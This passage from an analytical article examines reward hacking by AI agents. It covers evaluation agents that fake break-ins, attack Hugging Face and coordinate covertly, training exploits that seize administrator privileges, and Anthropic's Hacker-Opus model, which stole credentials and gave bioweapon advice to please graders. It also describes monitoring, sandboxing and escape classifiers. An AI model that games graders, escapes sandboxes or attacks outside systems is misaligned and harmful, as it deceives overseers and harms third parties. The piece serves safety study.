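| A computed flag, with no break-in | Fail | Pass |
| A convincing false break-in, without the flag | Fail | Fail |
| A computed flag and a convincing false break-in | Pass | Pass |

The agents expected a scorer that would require both the flag and a faked break-in, so they were attempting a multi-step hack, and the attack on Hugging Face was part of it. The scorer OpenAI used required only the flag, so neither the attack nor the days of work on faking a break-in added to the score. By 13 July, the agents had also not found a general way past the scorer they expected, so the multi-step hack had not succeeded.

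The agents already had a short exploit that worked, but they pursued a much longer one because they wrongly thought a check would catch the short one. This suggests that hardening a verifier could push an agent that has no honest way to succeed towards longer exploits. The agents failed to get past even an imaginary check, which is some evidence that such checks work, though many of the runs ended abruptly on 12 July for reasons the investigators don't know.

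The division of work among many agents is another complication, because the definition, like MONA, considers the rewards in one agent's trajectory. In July some agents ruined their own attempts so that others could learn from the result. For example, an agent near the end of its run would set a script to report on the scorer after the agent submitted its answer. The report couldn't improve that agent's score, and ordinary training wouldn't credit it with another agent's success.

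A full optimization horizon therefore doesn't directly explain this behaviour. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and says the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. A shorter horizon might still have discouraged the exploits that made cooperation useful, but nobody has tested this.

### What training had rewarded

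An agent's behaviour in an evaluation isn't direct evidence of what its training rewarded. The model doesn't learn from an evaluation, and its behaviour there may be a response to the prompt, an impossible task or messages from other agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate training, so the only evidence about training comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI reviewed records from the research model's training and found two exploits that closely match the definition of a multi-step hack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test inputs against but not see. The agent found that it could write files into the environment where the original was stored. It used this to read the original program, then copied it into its submission. Gaining access earned no reward by itself but was necessary for the copying. The submission received a positive reward, so training reinforced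 the exploit.

In the other, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular time in its "updated" field, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, gave itself full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. This also earned a positive reward.

So multi-step hacks do earn rewards in the training of frontier models. Both hacks also have obvious fixes, at least in hindsight. The developer could have stored the library where the agent couldn't write, and provided a way to set the time.

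OpenAI found that probing of this kind became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, increased sharply. Training therefore probably encouraged the behaviour seen in July, but these findings don't show how much of the increase came from the rewards for these exploits and how much from the model's growing ability.

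According to OpenAI, the vast majority of the cheating in training was much simpler and involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that such shortcuts can greatly affect scores on coding benchmarks. When it sealed the version history and restricted internet access, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Some of the decline may reflect the loss of legitimate online research. Even so, short exploits that have ordinary fixes seem to account for much of what developers see.

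The agents' attention to the scorer could also come from a more general motive. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The July agents seem to fit this description unusually well, since they adjusted to a check that didn't exist. But their prompt included a warning that they would fail if they used any other approach, which could explain some of their attention to the scorer.

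Single-step hacks can also be hard to trace to their cause. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts how several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often, a habit visible in a single reply. OpenAI believes the cause was a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those replies to train later models, so the habit in those models came from the training of an earlier one.

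### A model trained on known loopholes

In August 2026, a team at Anthropic reported a more direct test of whether reward hacking in training leads to incidents like the one in July. They used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of the company's Claude Opus models in 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. This was meant to approximate a real training run by a developer that had made little effort to prevent hacking. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

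Hacker-Opus learned to reward hack in training, then behaved much worse in simulations. In a cyber evaluation, it attacked another organisation's systems even after describing them as real. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it attacked its package manager, stole credentials, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. In another, it found notes by an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset but stopped for ethical reasons, and it still went ahead with an attack. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack in these tests.

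The behaviour spread beyond cybersecurity but stayed tied to reward. Hacker-Opus would tamper with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. It seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving wouldn't raise its score, so ordinary tests of its behaviour gave little sign of a problem. The team found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode.

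This is the strongest evidence so far that a learned motive matters more than the length of any one exploit. It also supports Byrnes's suggestion that a model can learn a motive for larger hacks from small ones, although Hacker-Opus showed nothing like the long-term scheming he expects.

The team concludes that frequent reward hacking in training can make models willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions. The experiment is less informative about whether learning short hacks leads models to carry out long ones, because the 80 environments may have rewarded some long exploits, as OpenAI's training did. To show that it does, researchers would have to count the necessary steps in both the training exploits and the simulated attacks.

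The comparison with the starting model shows that the additional training changed the model's behaviour. Separating the effect of the loopholes from the effect of the training itself requires a comparison with a model given the same amount of training in repaired versions of the same environments. The team concludes only tentatively that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents.

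When other researchers trained models on hackable tasks using only reinforcement learning, the results were milder. The models hacked often, but the hacking spread only to similar tasks and didn't lead to broader misbehaviour. How far hacking spreads evidently depends on the model or the training, so Hacker-Opus is evidence that it can spread widely, but not that it usually does.

If the result applies to commercial models, developers have a reason to fix even trivial loopholes, and a fix may come too late for a model that has already learned from the loophole. The July patch is consistent with this, since the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board was in use.

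### What the developers changed

OpenAI has responded to the July incident mostly with repairs and monitoring. The company is cutting research systems off from most of the internet, isolating risky agents from the machines they run on, and restricting or replacing the services that agents share. Several independent barriers now have to fail before an agent can get out. Unlike the early July patch, these changes don't depend on knowing which route an agent will try.

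OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The pause rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when staff saw the problem and let the run continue.

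The monitoring depends on models continuing to reason openly. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, and suggest this as one possible reason the agents made no effort to disguise theirs. OpenAI also plans to use more reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour during training, which risks teaching models to conceal that behaviour, as in the ransomware example.

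Instructions may help more than the July run suggests. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and system prompt used in its products. The ExploitGym agents also had instructions, but spent days trying to get around them. The product prompts include broader instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harm, which could explain part of the difference. A reduction this large is worth testing independently, preferably on tasks with no honest solution.

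None of the measures in OpenAI's plan shortens the optimization horizon. OpenAI describes persistence over long periods as crucial for complex work, so it has a strong reason to look for other measures. The plan shows what a leading developer considers practical, but it isn't evidence that these measures will be enough.

Anthropic's own models also reached real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It then added a classifier for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The alert is essential because an agent that is only blocked can try another route, and a person who investigates may find the broken task or loophole that prompted the attempt.

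### Exploits missing from the record

Developers can easily miss incidents, as Anthropic did in its own search. Its first search relied on AI agents and overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

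That incident went unnoticed for around seven months, although the evidence was in the company's own files. Exploits that leave less obvious traces than unexpected internet access could stay hidden for longer. OpenAI's review of its training has a similar weakness, because OpenAI had improved the search using what it learned from the July incident. The review covered millions of attempts but was best at finding behaviour of the same kind.

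Published cases can also give a false impression of how common long hacks are. Suppose a training run contains 1,000 short hacks and 10 long ones, and the developer notices 1 percent of the short hacks but half of the long ones, because the long ones set off alarms. Long hacks would then make up 5 of the 15 known cases, or a third, but only about 1 percent of all hacks in the run. If the long hacks instead consisted of harmless-looking steps, the record would understate how common they are and might include none.

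Developers also decide which incidents to publish and who may investigate them. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered and could remove non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely follow questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself contributed to the behaviour. The investigators took no payment except computing credit, and they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again.

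After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would ask what motivated an agent's behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. By then, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A systematic record would allow incident rates to be calculated if it also included the number of attempts in which nothing went wrong.
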